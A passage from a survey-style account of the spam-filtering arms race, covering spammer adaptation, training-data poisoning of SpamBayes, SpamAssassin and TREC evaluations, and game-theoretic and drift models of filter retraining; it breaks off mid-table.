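Such gains did not necessarily last. Goodman and colleagues report that some techniques worked well at Hotmail on a broad range of past mail, but that spammers adapted within a week of deployment. Past mail is a poor guide because the spammers who wrote it were not trying to beat the new technique. Fawcett had warned that most data mining researchers were not used to the source of their data reacting to what they built. He suggested hiding the methods from spammers, deceiving them, or updating faster.

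Filter makers responded mostly by updating their filters more often. In 2004 Graham-Cumming told buyers to insist on at least daily updates. Goodman and colleagues found that filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old.

By the standard set out earlier, filters appear to have kept pace with spammers. Labelling and training took far more work than before, but Goodman and colleagues judged that the problem for users had stabilized at a tolerable level. They give no yearly error rates, and they say it is unclear whether spam was becoming harder to filter or spammers were only rotating their tricks. When they ran old and new filters on old and new mail, the age of the mail made no material difference to performance, which slightly supports the idea that spammers were rotating tricks. Many researchers doubted that filters could ever cover every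 way of disguising content, so they turned to the sender's address and identity instead.

### Poisoning the training data

A filter that retrains on incoming mail can be poisoned, because outsiders can change what it learns through the messages they send. A poisoned message may affect the filter even if it never reaches the inbox.

For some years, poisoning seemed a minor threat. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) tested one attack on a filter that retrained on every message, using its own classifications as labels. He sent it spam messages that each contained a single made-up word, which made real spam words weaker evidence of spam. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 ordinary spam messages delivered. He concluded that poisoning was real but either impractical or easy to defeat, although he thought it deserved more research.

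In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, showed that a different aim made poisoning much cheaper. Their attacker wants the filter to block legitimate mail, until the user gives up and switches it off. The target was SpamBayes, a popular free filter. Apart from a correction for rare words, SpamBayes gives each word a score of

s / (s + h)

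where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. A score near 1 points to spam.

The attacker sends messages that each contain an entire dictionary. Suppose a user has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and "contract" appears in 5 of the spam and 50 of the legitimate ones. Its spam score is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01), or 0.09. Then 101 dictionary messages arrive and the user correctly marks them as spam. "Contract" now appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.68. Rarer words' scores rise more. A colleague's surname that had appeared in five legitimate messages and no spam would go from 0 to 0.95 if the attacker's list included it. Checking the labels would not help, because they are all correct.

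Nelson and colleagues ran this attack on a training set of 10,000 real messages. With a list of 90,000 words taken from Usenet discussions, an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure understates the attack's size because the attack messages were so long. At 2%, they contained over six times as many words and other tokens as all the original mail together, which a suspicious administrator could notice.

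They also tested a focused attack, which aims to block one message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam full of words the bid is likely to contain. When the attacker sent 300 messages to a mailbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words in the target was enough to change the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. They tested only 20 targets, so the percentage is rough.

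One of the two defenses tested measures the effect of each new message before accepting it for training. The defender trains a small filter on 20 messages, with and without the new one, and compares the results on 50 others, repeating this five times with different samples. Each dictionary message caused the filter to misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while ordinary spam never caused more than 4.4. The defense therefore caught every dictionary message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test. Checking each message takes several extra rounds of training, which would be a heavy burden for a service with a million training messages. The defense also failed against the focused attack, because the damage shows up only when the targeted message arrives.

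The other defense changed the thresholds rather than the poisoned scores. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail together, so new thresholds might still separate them. SpamBayes sorts mail into spam, legitimate and unsure. With this defense, it never classified legitimate mail as spam, but almost all spam ended up as unsure even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the mailbox, so the user had to sort it by hand.

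These were laboratory attacks, but spammers also interfered with the training of real filters, mainly through false labels. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of user reports at a large webmail provider and detected 1.1 million accounts that spammers appeared to have taken over and used to vote "not spam" on spam. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, counts at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's filter in this way between late November 2017 and early 2018.

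Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users can supply, comparing each new filter with the old one, and refusing to deploy a filter that fails on a fixed set of carefully chosen examples. These precautions make retraining safer but can slow it down. A limit on reports also restricts honest users, and a new spam campaign keeps reaching inboxes while engineers check the filter that would stop it.

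## 1998 to 2010: measuring whether the filters gained ground

Spammers kept inventing tricks and filter makers kept retraining, but that doesn't show whether filters were gaining ground. A more direct test is to run old filters on new spam and new filters on old spam. SpamAssassin suited this test because anyone could download its past releases, including the rules its developers were using at the time.

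### Six filters and twelve years of spam

Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), ran six SpamAssassin releases, dated from 2002 to 2009, on the same 2,223,353 spam messages, which had arrived between 1998 and early 2010. They switched off blocklists and other checks that relied on outside information, because that information had changed and old copies were not always available. Each release could therefore use only a message's text and headers.

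For each message, Guerra and colleagues identified the release with the most rules matching it. Every release except the oldest, which had no earlier release to compete with, did best on spam from the year before it came out. Release 3.2.0, from January 2007, was the best match for over 65% of the spam from 2006 but for under 30% of the spam from 2007. When the researchers counted only the rules that each release had introduced, those rules matched fewer and fewer messages after the release came out, except for the newest release, which spammers had had little time to study.

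Guerra and colleagues conclude that spammers started dropping their old tactics as soon as a new release could detect them. This is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Developers write rules for spam that has already arrived, so a release would fit the previous year's spam best even if no spammer had looked at SpamAssassin. A falling share also means only that some other release matched more rules, not that the release was missing more spam.

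The source of the spam also changed between 2006 and 2007. All of it came from an archive kept by Bruce Guenter, who saved his own spam and planted bait addresses to attract more. Guenter explains in *SPAM Archive* that one of his traps took in growing amounts of spam during 2006, all duplicates of messages he was already receiving, and that he disabled it. If many of those duplicates came from campaigns that release 3.2.0 matched well, closing the trap would have lowered the share of spam it matched in 2007, even if no spammer had reacted to the filter.

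Mason, who wrote SpamAssassin, had earlier tracked how well a single rule worked over time. The rule looked for an unusual format in the line of characters that separates the parts of a message. It matched 17.5% of the spam in a large collection and none of the legitimate mail. *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) reports that the rule entered the project's public source code in May 2004 and reached ordinary users that September. It worked about as well in September as it had in May, declined a little after the release, and still matched a good portion of spam a year after it became public. Mason suspected that most spammers cared more about getting past the filters of large providers such as AOL than about evading SpamAssassin. He also guessed that many used pirated bulk-mailing software and could not get updates.

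In 2010, the newest release was the best match for about 60% of spam. Older releases were the best match for the rest, with 3.2.0 alone accounting for over 15%. Guerra and colleagues infer that spammers were at different stages, some using the latest techniques and others still relying on old software. A filter tuned mainly to the latest techniques may therefore start missing spam from the old software again.

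### Techniques that disappeared and techniques that survived

In 2006 Pu and Webb used SpamAssassin's rules to track how common individual spamming techniques were each month. Some techniques went extinct, meaning their share of spam fell to or near zero. Others coexisted with the filters, meaning they stayed in use even though filters could detect them. According to Irwin and Friedman's *Spam Construction Trends*, 236 of the 495 rules (48%) showed extinction, 64 (13%) showed coexistence, and 195 (39%) followed a mixed or erratic course.

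Irwin and Friedman repeated Pu and Webb's study on 169,274 messages sent to South African mail servers between 2003 and 2007. They classed 51% of the rules as extinct, 31% as coexisting and 18% as mixed. They had to write their own definitions of these groups because Pu and Webb had not published their exact ones. Their extinct group included rules that had hardly ever matched anything, so the 51% figure does not mean that half of all spamming techniques became common and then disappeared.

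Guerra and colleagues compared how common each technique was before and after a release began to detect it:

| Technique | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Outlook message number | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 23% | 4% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer gives four numbers as its name | 2% | 9% |

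Most techniques became less common after detection. Some would have declined anyway, because developers tend to write rules for whatever is common at the time, and common techniques fall out of use in time. For example, the use of HTML code to disguise words peaked in 2003 and was declining by the end of that year, but SpamAssassin's rules against it first appeared in release 3.0.0 in 2004. If filters caused the decline, other filters must have started it. At Hotmail, numeric codes vanished soon after Microsoft began detecting them, which is better evidence that spammers reacted directly to detection.

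Half of the ten surviving techniques that Guerra and colleagues list concern the name a sending computer gives when it connects to a mail server. Spammers were sending much of their mail through hijacked home computers, and they may have found it easier to reword a sales pitch than to disguise the machines. A technique's survival is good for a filter, because a rule that still matches spam years later needs no replacement. The technique remains worth using for the spammer only if the rule's points don't push the message over the threshold, or if enough recipients have no such filter.

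An earlier study, Terry Sullivan's *The Myth of Spam Volatility* (2004), had suggested that spam changed little over time. Juntunen (2004), writing to the SpamBayes developers' mailing list, says he supplied the data by running about 12,000 messages, saved since late 2000, through SpamAssassin. According to Guerra and colleagues, Sullivan analyzed 2,500 messages with principal component analysis, which finds combinations of features that vary together. Two combinations captured 86% of the variation in which rules the messages matched. The larger, with 70% of the variation, did not change over time, while the smaller, with 16%, did.

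Most of the differences between spam messages had nothing to do with when they arrived. A pill advertisement and a request for help moving money out of Nigeria match different rules in any year. But this is little help in predicting how long a filter will last, because a small change can be enough to evade it, as Lowd and Meek's padding experiments showed. Sullivan's method would also have missed some of the changes in spam. As far as Juntunen understood, Sullivan did not analyze the text of the messages, and SpamAssassin's rules detect only techniques that somebody has already noticed.

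### How much spam the releases caught

Counting matched rules doesn't reveal how much spam a filter stops. Guerra and colleagues came closer to this by recording whether each release gave a message at least the default 5 points. A clustering algorithm then sorted the messages into four groups according to which releases had caught them. The bottom row of the table averages the groups according to their size:

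| Group of spam | Share of archive | 2002 release | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic spam | 41% | 57% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| Common from about 2004 | 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
| Growing from 2007 | 12% | 18% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Mostly from before 2002 | 11% | 17% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 0% |
| All spam | 100% | 30% | 39% | 35% | 44% | 80% | 87% |

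The newest release caught almost three times as much of the archive as the oldest. This is weak evidence of steady progress, because the archive holds far more spam from its later years than from its early ones, and the developers of the newer releases had already seen most of it. The spam that grew from 2007 is a fairer test of the January 2007 release, which caught none of it. The archive also contains no legitimate mail, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a release caught more spam partly by blocking more real messages.

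The newest release did worse than older ones on the oldest spam. It caught none of the last group, whereas the 2007 release had caught a third. Guerra and colleagues suspect that filters from before 2002 caught these messages so well that they nearly disappeared, and that developers then stopped maintaining rules for them. Developers generally added new rules only once a type of spam made up more than about 10% of the total. This was sensible for volunteers with limited time, but it made it easier for anyone reviving an old method to evade the filter. The last group was growing slightly by 2010. Guerra and colleagues suggest running old and new filters together.

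One person's spam may also be a poor guide to everyone else's. *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2013) found that under 5% of the spam in Guenter's archive had image attachments in every year studied. Yet IBM had put image spam at over 40% of all spam by the end of 2006. Either the researchers' count missed many images or Guenter's addresses received little image spam.

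### Rule turnover

The number of rules that developers had to replace is a rough measure of their work. Of the 655 rules in the 2002 release that the study covered, the developers removed 347 by the 2003 release and kept 308, or 47%. Of the 636 rules in the 2007 release, they kept 383, or 60%, in the 2009 release.

These percentages understate the difference, because the first covers 9 months and the second covers 29. If rules disappear at a constant rate, the share that survives one year is 0.47^(12/9), or 37%, for the first interval and 0.60^(12/29), or 81%, for the last.

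| Interval | Months | Rules kept | Share kept | Share kept per year | New rules per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 to 2003 | 9 | 308 of 655 | 47% | 37% | 31 |
| 2003 to 2004 | 11 | 276 of 591 | 47% | 44% | 17 |
| 2004 to 2005 | 12 | 341 of 463 | 74% | 74% | 13 |
| 2005 to 2007 | 19 | 269 of 500 | 54% | 68% | 19 |
| 2007 to 2009 | 29 | 383 of 636 | 60% | 81% | 3 |

The dates are approximate. Guerra and colleagues put the 2004 release in June, while Mason says September. Using September changes the yearly figures for the second and third intervals to 52% and 67%, which makes the upward trend smoother.

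The clear slowdown in rule turnover is weak evidence of convergence. A decline in the work needed is one sign of convergence, but SpamAssassin also used blocklists and a learned filter. The developers may have shifted their effort to those, or there may have been fewer developers. Convergence also requires the error rate to stay low, and the study has no yearly error rates for ordinary users.

Nor does every lost rule represent a victory for spammers. Developers may remove a rule because spammers have given up the technique, because the rule has started to match legitimate mail, or because a broader rule has replaced it. The result also depends on which rules one counts. Irwin and Friedman compared all the tests in versions 3.1 and 3.2, including those that Guerra and colleagues had left out. They found that 383 of 795 survived, or 48% instead of 54%. (The 383 survivors between 2007 and 2009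 are a different set.)

### The TREC tests

A better test would use legitimate mail as well as spam and let each filter learn as it would in use. In 2005 the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a program supported by the US government that compares systems for searching and sorting text, added such a test for spam filters, led by Cormack.

Each filter received messages in order of arrival. It scored a message, was then told the correct label, and could learn from it before the next one. The main measure was the chance that a randomly chosen spam message would score lower than a randomly chosen legitimate one. This measure doesn't depend on the threshold for blocking mail, so a filter could not improve its result just by blocking more.

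The first year's results covered filters from 12 participants and five popular free filters, according to Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2006). Cormack and Lynam (2005), in *TREC 2005 Spam Track*, report that the best filter had an error of 0.02% on the public test messages. It missed 1.8% of the spam when its threshold was set to block one legitimate message in 1,000. At the same setting, a version of SpamAssassin missed 2.6% and POPFile missed 7.4%.

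In 2006 Cormack looked for signs that spam was becoming harder to filter. A volunteer known as X, who had supplied mail from 2003 and 2004 for the first test, now supplied mail from October 2005 to April 2006. X's spam had grown by about half between the two periods. According to *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview*, some of the new spam was left out at random so that the new collection matched the old one in size and in its ratio of spam to legitimate mail. This let the comparison measure the difficulty of the messages rather than their number.

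*The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2007) found that the new mail was no harder to filter than the old, and that both the best and the typical filter did better than the year before. It concluded that "spammers have not defeated content-based filters."

A filter trained on mail even a few weeks old did much worse than a freshly trained one. If spam changed that quickly, it seems odd that new mail was no harder to filter than mail from two years earlier.

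The two findings are compatible because they describe different filters. In the TREC tests, each filter had just learned from mail sent in the same year as the mail it was tested on. The similar results for 2004 and 2006 mean that spam was no harder to learn in 2006 than in 2004. By contrast, a filter that stopped learning a few weeks ago has missed whatever changed since. Together, the findings suggest that filters were keeping pace.

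The TREC tests also give some idea of how much fresh labels help. In one version, the filters received each label only after a delay meant to represent several days. On X's new mail, the delay raised the best filter's error from 0.036% to 0.065%. Seven of the nine groups' main filters did worse, and two did slightly better. Some of the loss may have come from the start of the test, when the filters had to score hundreds of messages before seeing any labels.

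*Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters* (Martins da Cruz and Cormack, 2009) measured ageing over a longer period and found that old filters got worse, by amounts that varied a great deal between mailboxes. Each filter was trained on one month of a user's mail and tested on a later month, using the same measure of error. For X, the error was 0.02% with fresh training mail, 0.2% with mail about six months old and 0.1% with mail about seven months old. For a French user, the error rose only from about 0.015% to 0.025% over most of a year, a difference small enough to be chance.

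When the researchers first tried mixing old and new mail, a filter trained on old legitimate mail and new spam missed almost no spam but blocked a lot of legitimate mail. It had learned to recognize new messages instead of spam, using clues in the headers such as dates, daylight saving time and the mail server's software version. Removing all the headers made the error about ten times as large, so the researchers searched for the misleading clues and removed only those.

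### Rotation or progress

Spammers may have been making absolute progress, meaning that they were finding techniques that are harder to detect even for a filter trained on them. They may instead have been rotating, dropping a technique when filters caught up and returning to it when filters had forgotten it. Rotation makes old filters fail without making spam any harder to learn. So does a stream of tricks that are always new but no more difficult than the last ones. These possibilities predict different results:

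| If spammers are | A freshly trained filter on newer mail | A frozen filter over time | A filter trained on all past spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making progress | does worse | does worse | does worse |
| Rotating | does about as well | does worse, then better when old tricks return | does well once it has seen every trick |
| Finding new but equally easy tricks | does about as well | does worse and stays worse | keeps missing the newest tricks |

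The TREC results are evidence against progress, at least up to 2006, but they can't show whether spammers were rotating through a limited set of tricks or continually inventing new ones. A filter that remembered every trick in a limited set would eventually need little retraining, whereas an endless supply of new tricks would require retraining indefinitely, however easy each one was to learn.

There are some signs that spammers returned to old tactics and subjects. Release 3.2.0 was the best match for a growing share of spam in 2010, and Guerra and colleagues suspect that spammers had noticed that the newer release was weak against an old tactic. Wang and colleagues used software to group the spam in Guenter's archive by topic, and found that business offers lost first place to software advertisements and then regained it. Offers of free products also led twice, and the leading topic changed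 more often after 2004. But a topic may return because it has become profitable again, and spammers can use a new disguise to sell an old product.

Bhuthegowda (2018), in *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, compared filters trained on a single year of Guenter's spam with one trained on many years. Filters trained on spam from 2005, 2010 or 2015 were quite accurate on spam from earlier and later years. A filter trained on a sample from every year between 2000 and 2016 did better. A filter trained only on spam from 2000 was much less accurate on spam sent after 2001, perhaps because there was so little spam to train it on.

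This is not good evidence for convergence, because the legitimate mail was less varied. All of it came from the energy company Enron and dated from around 2000 and 2001, so a filter could do well just by recognizing Enron's mail. The names "dave" and "daren" were among the strongest signs of a legitimate message. Many of the strongest signs of spam were the names of character encodings. Bhuthegowda thinks these might be missing from the Enron messages simply because those messages are older. Although Bhuthegowda had left out the headers, the filters may still have been separating old mail from new, the same mistake that Martins da Cruz and Cormack had found in their own filter.

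Saved mail has another limitation, which a better choice of legitimate messages would not remove. Its senders were not responding to the filter being tested, whereas Hotmail's spammers had adapted to some new techniques within a week. If a large provider had used a filter trained on every old trick, rotating those tricks would have stopped working, and spammers would have had more reason to look for new ones.

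## 2004 to 2026: what theory says about retraining against an adversary

From 2004, researchers got around the limits of archived spam by mathematically modeling the spammer as someone who studies the current filter and changes messages to evade it. These models are far simpler than real spam, but they can show under what conditions retraining would end and how much abuse would still get through at that point.

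### Filter and spammer as players

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated filtering as a game between the spammer and the filter. The spammer gains from each delivered message but loses something with each change, since a message altered too much no longer sells anything. In the experiments, the spammer gained 20 points for each spam delivered and lost 1 for each word added or replaced. The filter gained 1 point for each message it classified correctly and lost 1 for each spam it delivered. For each legitimate message it blocked, it lost 10, 100 or 1,000 points, depending on the experiment.

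These points determine the filter's threshold. With the smallest penalty, blocking a legitimate message lowers the score by 11 points (from 1 to −10), and delivering spam lowers it by 2 (from 1 to −1). The filter should therefore block a message when the odds of spam exceed 11/2, or 5.5 to 1. The larger penalties raise the threshold to 50.5 to 1 and 500.5 to 1.

If the filter uses Naive Bayes and the spammer knows every word's weight, the spammer's best response is the set of changes with the smallest total penalty that brings the odds of spam below the threshold. The changes are worth making only if that penalty is less than the value of the message. The message from the earlier example has odds of 225 to 1. If the spammer can pad it with words that lower the odds as much as "meeting" does, it needs no extra words at the highest threshold, one at the middle threshold and two at the lowest.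 A spammer willing to accept a penalty of 20 points can easily add two.

If every added word carries the same penalty, the spammer adds the most innocent words first. The problem is harder when long words carry a larger penalty than short ones, or when each word has its own list of possible synonyms. Dalvi and colleagues found approximate solutions for these cases, taking an average of at most about half a second per message.

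The filter's designers can work out the same response and prepare for it. When an innocent-looking message arrives, the improved filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that a spammer would have turned into this one, and counts the total as evidence of spam. It is also less likely to flag a suspicious message that a spammer could easily have disguised but that arrived undisguised, because that message probably came from somebody else.

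Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list had received. The table shows how much spam got through with the smallest penalty for blocking legitimate mail:

| What the spammer does | Missed by ordinary Naive Bayes | Missed by the improved filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not tested |
| Adds up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
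| Adds up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Padding completely defeated the ordinary filter. The improved filter missed about a fifth of the padded spam, as the ordinary filter had before anyone attacked it, and a third of the spam when the spammer used synonyms. The ordinary filter blocked two legitimate messages, while the improved one blocked none in the padding tests and one in the synonym test.

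The recovery depended on the generous assumptions that the filter's designer knew the spammer's costs and budget exactly, and that the spammer knew the original filter perfectly but nothing about the improvement. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter perfectly. They proved that a spammer who can only send test messages to a filter based on word weights can still find, in a manageable number of tests, an evasion that takes at most twice the minimum number of word changes.

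### Why tracking drift is not enough

A filter can track drift by retraining on recent mail. This assumes that next week's mail will resemble last week's. Dalvi and colleagues objected that such methods allow for ordinary drift but not adversarial drift.

They ran the game for many rounds with a spammer who could only add words. In the first round, the spammer pads messages with the available words most typical of legitimate mail. A Naive Bayes model trained on that round's mail stops treating those words as signs of legitimate mail because they now appear in so much spam, and the spammer switches to others. The next model is trained only on the new mail, where the first set of words again appears mainly in legitimate messages, so the spammer goes back to them. The filter's score alternated between two values and never settled, although the improved filter beat ordinary Naive Bayes in every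 round.

Spammers can rotate among techniques without planning to, because each model is trained only on the latest round of spam and no longer detects the techniques from the round before.

Suppose the engineers keep every evasion they have collected and each new filter blocks all of them, so that no collected evasion works again. If the spammer has a limited number of versions to choose from, the loop must eventually stop, because each round uses up at least one. At that point, the spammer cannot turn any spam in the collection into a version that gets through.

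That guarantee covers only spam that the engineers have collected and only the kinds of change they have considered. It does not extend to legitimate mail, and a filter that blocks every past evasion may block many real messages too.

The loop may also take too long to be useful. The six-letter word in the earlier example had 161,050 disguised spellings. A filter that learned one a day would need about 440 years to cover them, and a message with two such words has about 26 billion combinations. In practice, one good feature can cover many related evasions, as removing punctuation did for these spellings. But Dalvi and colleagues expected that filters facing adversaries would always need regular human intervention, and they thought the realistic aim was to make that work easier.

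A more direct approach would be to calculate which filter the game would end with and deploy it at once. Dalvi and colleagues proved that a simple version of the game always has an equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing alone. But the equilibrium is hard to find because there are so many possible filters. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 different messages, and the number of ways to sort those into spam and legitimate mail has 309 digits.

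### An equilibrium with some abuse left

In *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2011) focused on how the game ends. They argued that the two sides may stop adapting because further changes would leave each of them worse off.

Their opening example is a detector that looks for hijacked computers by counting the emails each machine sends. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1% of innocent computers send more than 100 emails a day and 5% send more than 50. If the operator accepts false alarms on 1% of innocent machines, it sets the threshold at 100. A spammer who used to send 1,000 emails a day from each hijacked machine would then settle at 100, because sending more would expose the machine and sending fewer would lose money for no benefit. Lowering the threshold to 50 would catch the spammer, but would also flag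 five times as many innocent computers.

At this equilibrium, neither side has a reason to change its strategy, so the detector needs no more retraining. Yet 10,000 hijacked computers would still send a million spam messages a day. The retraining workload falls, as it would if the detector were converging on a low error rate, but errors may still be common.

In the general model, the spammer moves first and chooses a disguise. The operator sees the disguised items and retrains the filter as well as possible. A rational spammer anticipates this and chooses the disguise that will earn the most after the retraining. The model slightly overstates the filter's performance because it leaves out the period when a new disguise works because the filter has not yet been updated.

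Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues simulated the simplest case, a filter with one feature. Legitimate items averaged 5 on it and abusive items averaged 1, with so little overlap that the best filter misclassified 0.22% of all items. The spammer gained 1 for each abusive item that got through, minus a penalty for each unit the spammer had shifted the item's value to disguise it.

When disguise carried no penalty, even a filter retrained on the disguised items missed a significant proportion of them. As the penalty rose, the spammer used less disguise and the filter's error fell. At a penalty of 0.2 per unit, the spammer's profit was close to zero, because moving a typical abusive item from 1 to 5 would use up 0.8 of its value. At a penalty of 0.7, the spammer disguised almost nothing, and the filter worked nearly as well as it had before the game began.

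A filter can perform well before spammers react and still perform poorly in the long run. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues recommended comparing features by how well they would work at equilibrium, before paying to collect them. They also found that the equilibrium error and the spammer's profit both rose when the penalty for blocking a legitimate item increased. Retraining therefore doesn't remove the trade-off between blocking legitimate items and letting spam through.

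If no combination of existing features gives an acceptable equilibrium, the operator has to find new features or make disguise more expensive. The calculation assumes that the costs of evasion are known, but for real spammers they have to be measured. It also assumes a fixed set of disguises and a fixed type of filter. If a spammer thought of a disguise outside that set, or the operator added a feature, the equilibrium would have to be calculated again.

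### Training for spam that nobody has sent yet

If evasion is predictable, designers might be able to train a filter against it before it happens. Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer (2012), in *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics*, trained a filter against a hypothetical spammer and then ran it on four years' worth of mail without retraining it.

The study used about 128,000 emails from 1999 to 2006, including spam from Guenter's archive. A statistical method condensed more than 250,000 word features into 20 combined ones, making each message a point in 20-dimensional space. The imagined spammer could shift messages in any direction to cause as many errors as possible, but the penalty rose steeply with the length of the shift. The training algorithm chose the filter's weights to keep errors low after the most damaging shift. It also penalized large weights, which stops a filter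 from relying too heavily on a few features.

Colbaugh and colleagues trained this filter and a well-tuned Naive Bayes filter on the oldest 1,000 legitimate messages and the oldest 1,000 spam messages. A Naive Bayes filter could reach about 97% accuracy on mail from the training period. They then tested both filters on the following 16 quarters of mail without retraining. The accuracy of Naive Bayes fell substantially, while that of the filter trained against the imagined spammer hardly fell at all.

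This result is more encouraging than anything in the SpamAssassin or TREC tests, because a frozen filter whose error stays level is the first sign of convergence. But the test again used archived mail, so no spammer had looked for shifts that the training had not covered.

The comparison also doesn't show how much the imagined spammer contributed. Colbaugh and colleagues compared their filter with Naive Bayes rather than with the same filter trained without the spammer, so some of the advantage may have come from the different learning algorithm. The legitimate mail came from a mixture of public sources, so a filter may have learned to recognize those sources as well as spam, as in the Enron tests.

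Some evidence suggests that spam changes predictably. Between January 2001 and July 2003, the average values of 20 features in spam moved almost steadily towards the values in legitimate mail, which hardly changed. In *Increasing Cyber Resilience via Predictability-Based Defense* (2013), Colbaugh, Glass and Zage looked for the same pattern in two collections each of spam, phishing and malicious software. They followed the five most significant features in each collection, and in 28 of the 30 cases the abusive items had moved towards the legitimate ones.

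Successful evasion should make spam look more like legitimate mail, but the way the features were chosen could explain part of the change. If a feature was chosen because spam and legitimate mail happened to differ greatly on it at first, the difference will tend to shrink later even if nobody is evading the filter. Knowing the general direction of change is also less useful than knowing spammers' next trick. Spam had been moving closer to legitimate mail throughout the years when filter makers were updating their filters daily.

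The same group considered making the filter harder to predict instead. The defender randomly divides the features into several sets, trains a separate filter on each, and keeps switching between them. Colbaugh and colleagues proved that, in their model, switching uniformly at random is the best policy if the attacker adapts well or if all the filters are equally good. A spammer who sends a test message then learns less about the filter that will check the next one. The drawback is that each filter uses only some of the available features.

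### The floor that drift puts under the error

Steady movement in one direction is easier to handle because a designer can prepare for it. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, had already asked how well any learning method can do when it cannot rely on such a pattern. In their model, the correct way to sort items changes slightly after every labelled example, and the amount of drift is the share of items whose correct label changes in one step.

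They studied two kinds of rule. One adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, like most of the filters described so far. The other checks whether each feature lies within a certain range. For both, they proved that no method can guarantee an error rate of e if the drift per example is greater than

constant × e² / n

where n is the number of features and e is below 1/12. This holds even with unlimited computing power. Rearranging it gives the lowest error that any method can guarantee, which is proportional to √(n × drift). Constant drift therefore puts a floor under the error.

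Collecting more old examples doesn't lower the minimum error rate, because they reflect a rule that no longer applies. Helmbold and Long showed that a simple method comes close to the best possible result. It picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on a limited number of the most recent examples.

Faster labelling lowers the floor, because drift in the model is measured per labelled example, not per day. If the world changes at a fixed speed, labelling four times as many items a day cuts the drift between examples to a quarter and halves the floor, while labelling a quarter as many doubles the floor. Cutting the floor to a tenth takes a hundred times as many labels a day.

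With drift of this kind, convergence is impossible. If the operator does less work, the error rises. The best an operator can do is keep up with the changes, and each further improvement takes more work than the last. This is true even without an arms race, because Helmbold and Long assumed that the whole sequence of changes was fixed before the learner saw any examples.

The result describes the worst case, though, and some drift is much easier to follow. The formula also contains an unspecified constant, so nobody can use it to calculate the floor for a real spam filter. The model keeps the mix of items the same and changes their correct labels. In spam filtering, mostly the messages change, while people's idea of spam stays much the same.

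### When retraining settles down

Helmbold and Long's drift does not depend on the filter. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, studied the opposite case, where the data change only because somebody deploys a new model. They asked when repeated retraining reaches a stable point, meaning a model that would not change if it were retrained on the data its own deployment produces.

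Their answer depends on three quantities, which can be called R, L and C:

- R is how far the data move when the model changes by one unit.
- L is how strongly a change in the data or the model can alter the direction in which training pushes the model.
- C is how sharply the training error rises as the model moves away from the best fit.

The retrained model changes less in response to new data when C is high, and the data change more in response to a new model when R is high. Perdomo and colleagues proved that each round of retraining multiplies the distance between the model and the stable point by at most R × L / C. If this factor is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold. With a factor of 0.9, the same reduction can take 66 rounds.

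If the data respond more strongly than this, retraining may never settle. One of the paper's examples is purely numerical, but it is easy to read as evasion. Suppose a filter's only setting is its estimate, between 0 and 1, of how much of the next batch of spam will consist of pictures. If the estimate is at least one half, spammers send only text. If it is lower, they send only pictures. A filter set to 1 receives only text and retrains to 0. The spammers then send only pictures, and the filter retrains to 1. Its squared error is 1 in every round, four times that of a filter left at one half.

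The theorem also assumes that the response to a given model never changes, so deploying the same model in two different years must produce the same data both times. That may be reasonable for spammers who choose by habit from a fixed set of tricks, but it isn't for spammers who invent new ones.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, worked out a case simple enough to follow by hand. Each round of retraining produces

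next = a × s + b × current

Here s is a signal present in the data regardless of the model, a is the signal's strength, and b is how strongly the current model affects the data. Hardt mainly discusses positive values of b. For example, when a video platform predicts a long watch time for a video, it shows the video more prominently, which increases its watch time.

As an illustration, a negative b can stand for evasion, although Hardt does not apply the formula to spam. Let the model be the weight that a filter gives to one phrase. The more weight the phrase has, the more spammers avoid it, and the less it indicates spam in the next round's data. Suppose a and s are both 1 and the filter starts with a weight of 0:

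| Round | b = −0.5 | b = −1.2 | b = −1.2 with a penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.24 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.63 | −0.49 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 1.59 | 0.49 |
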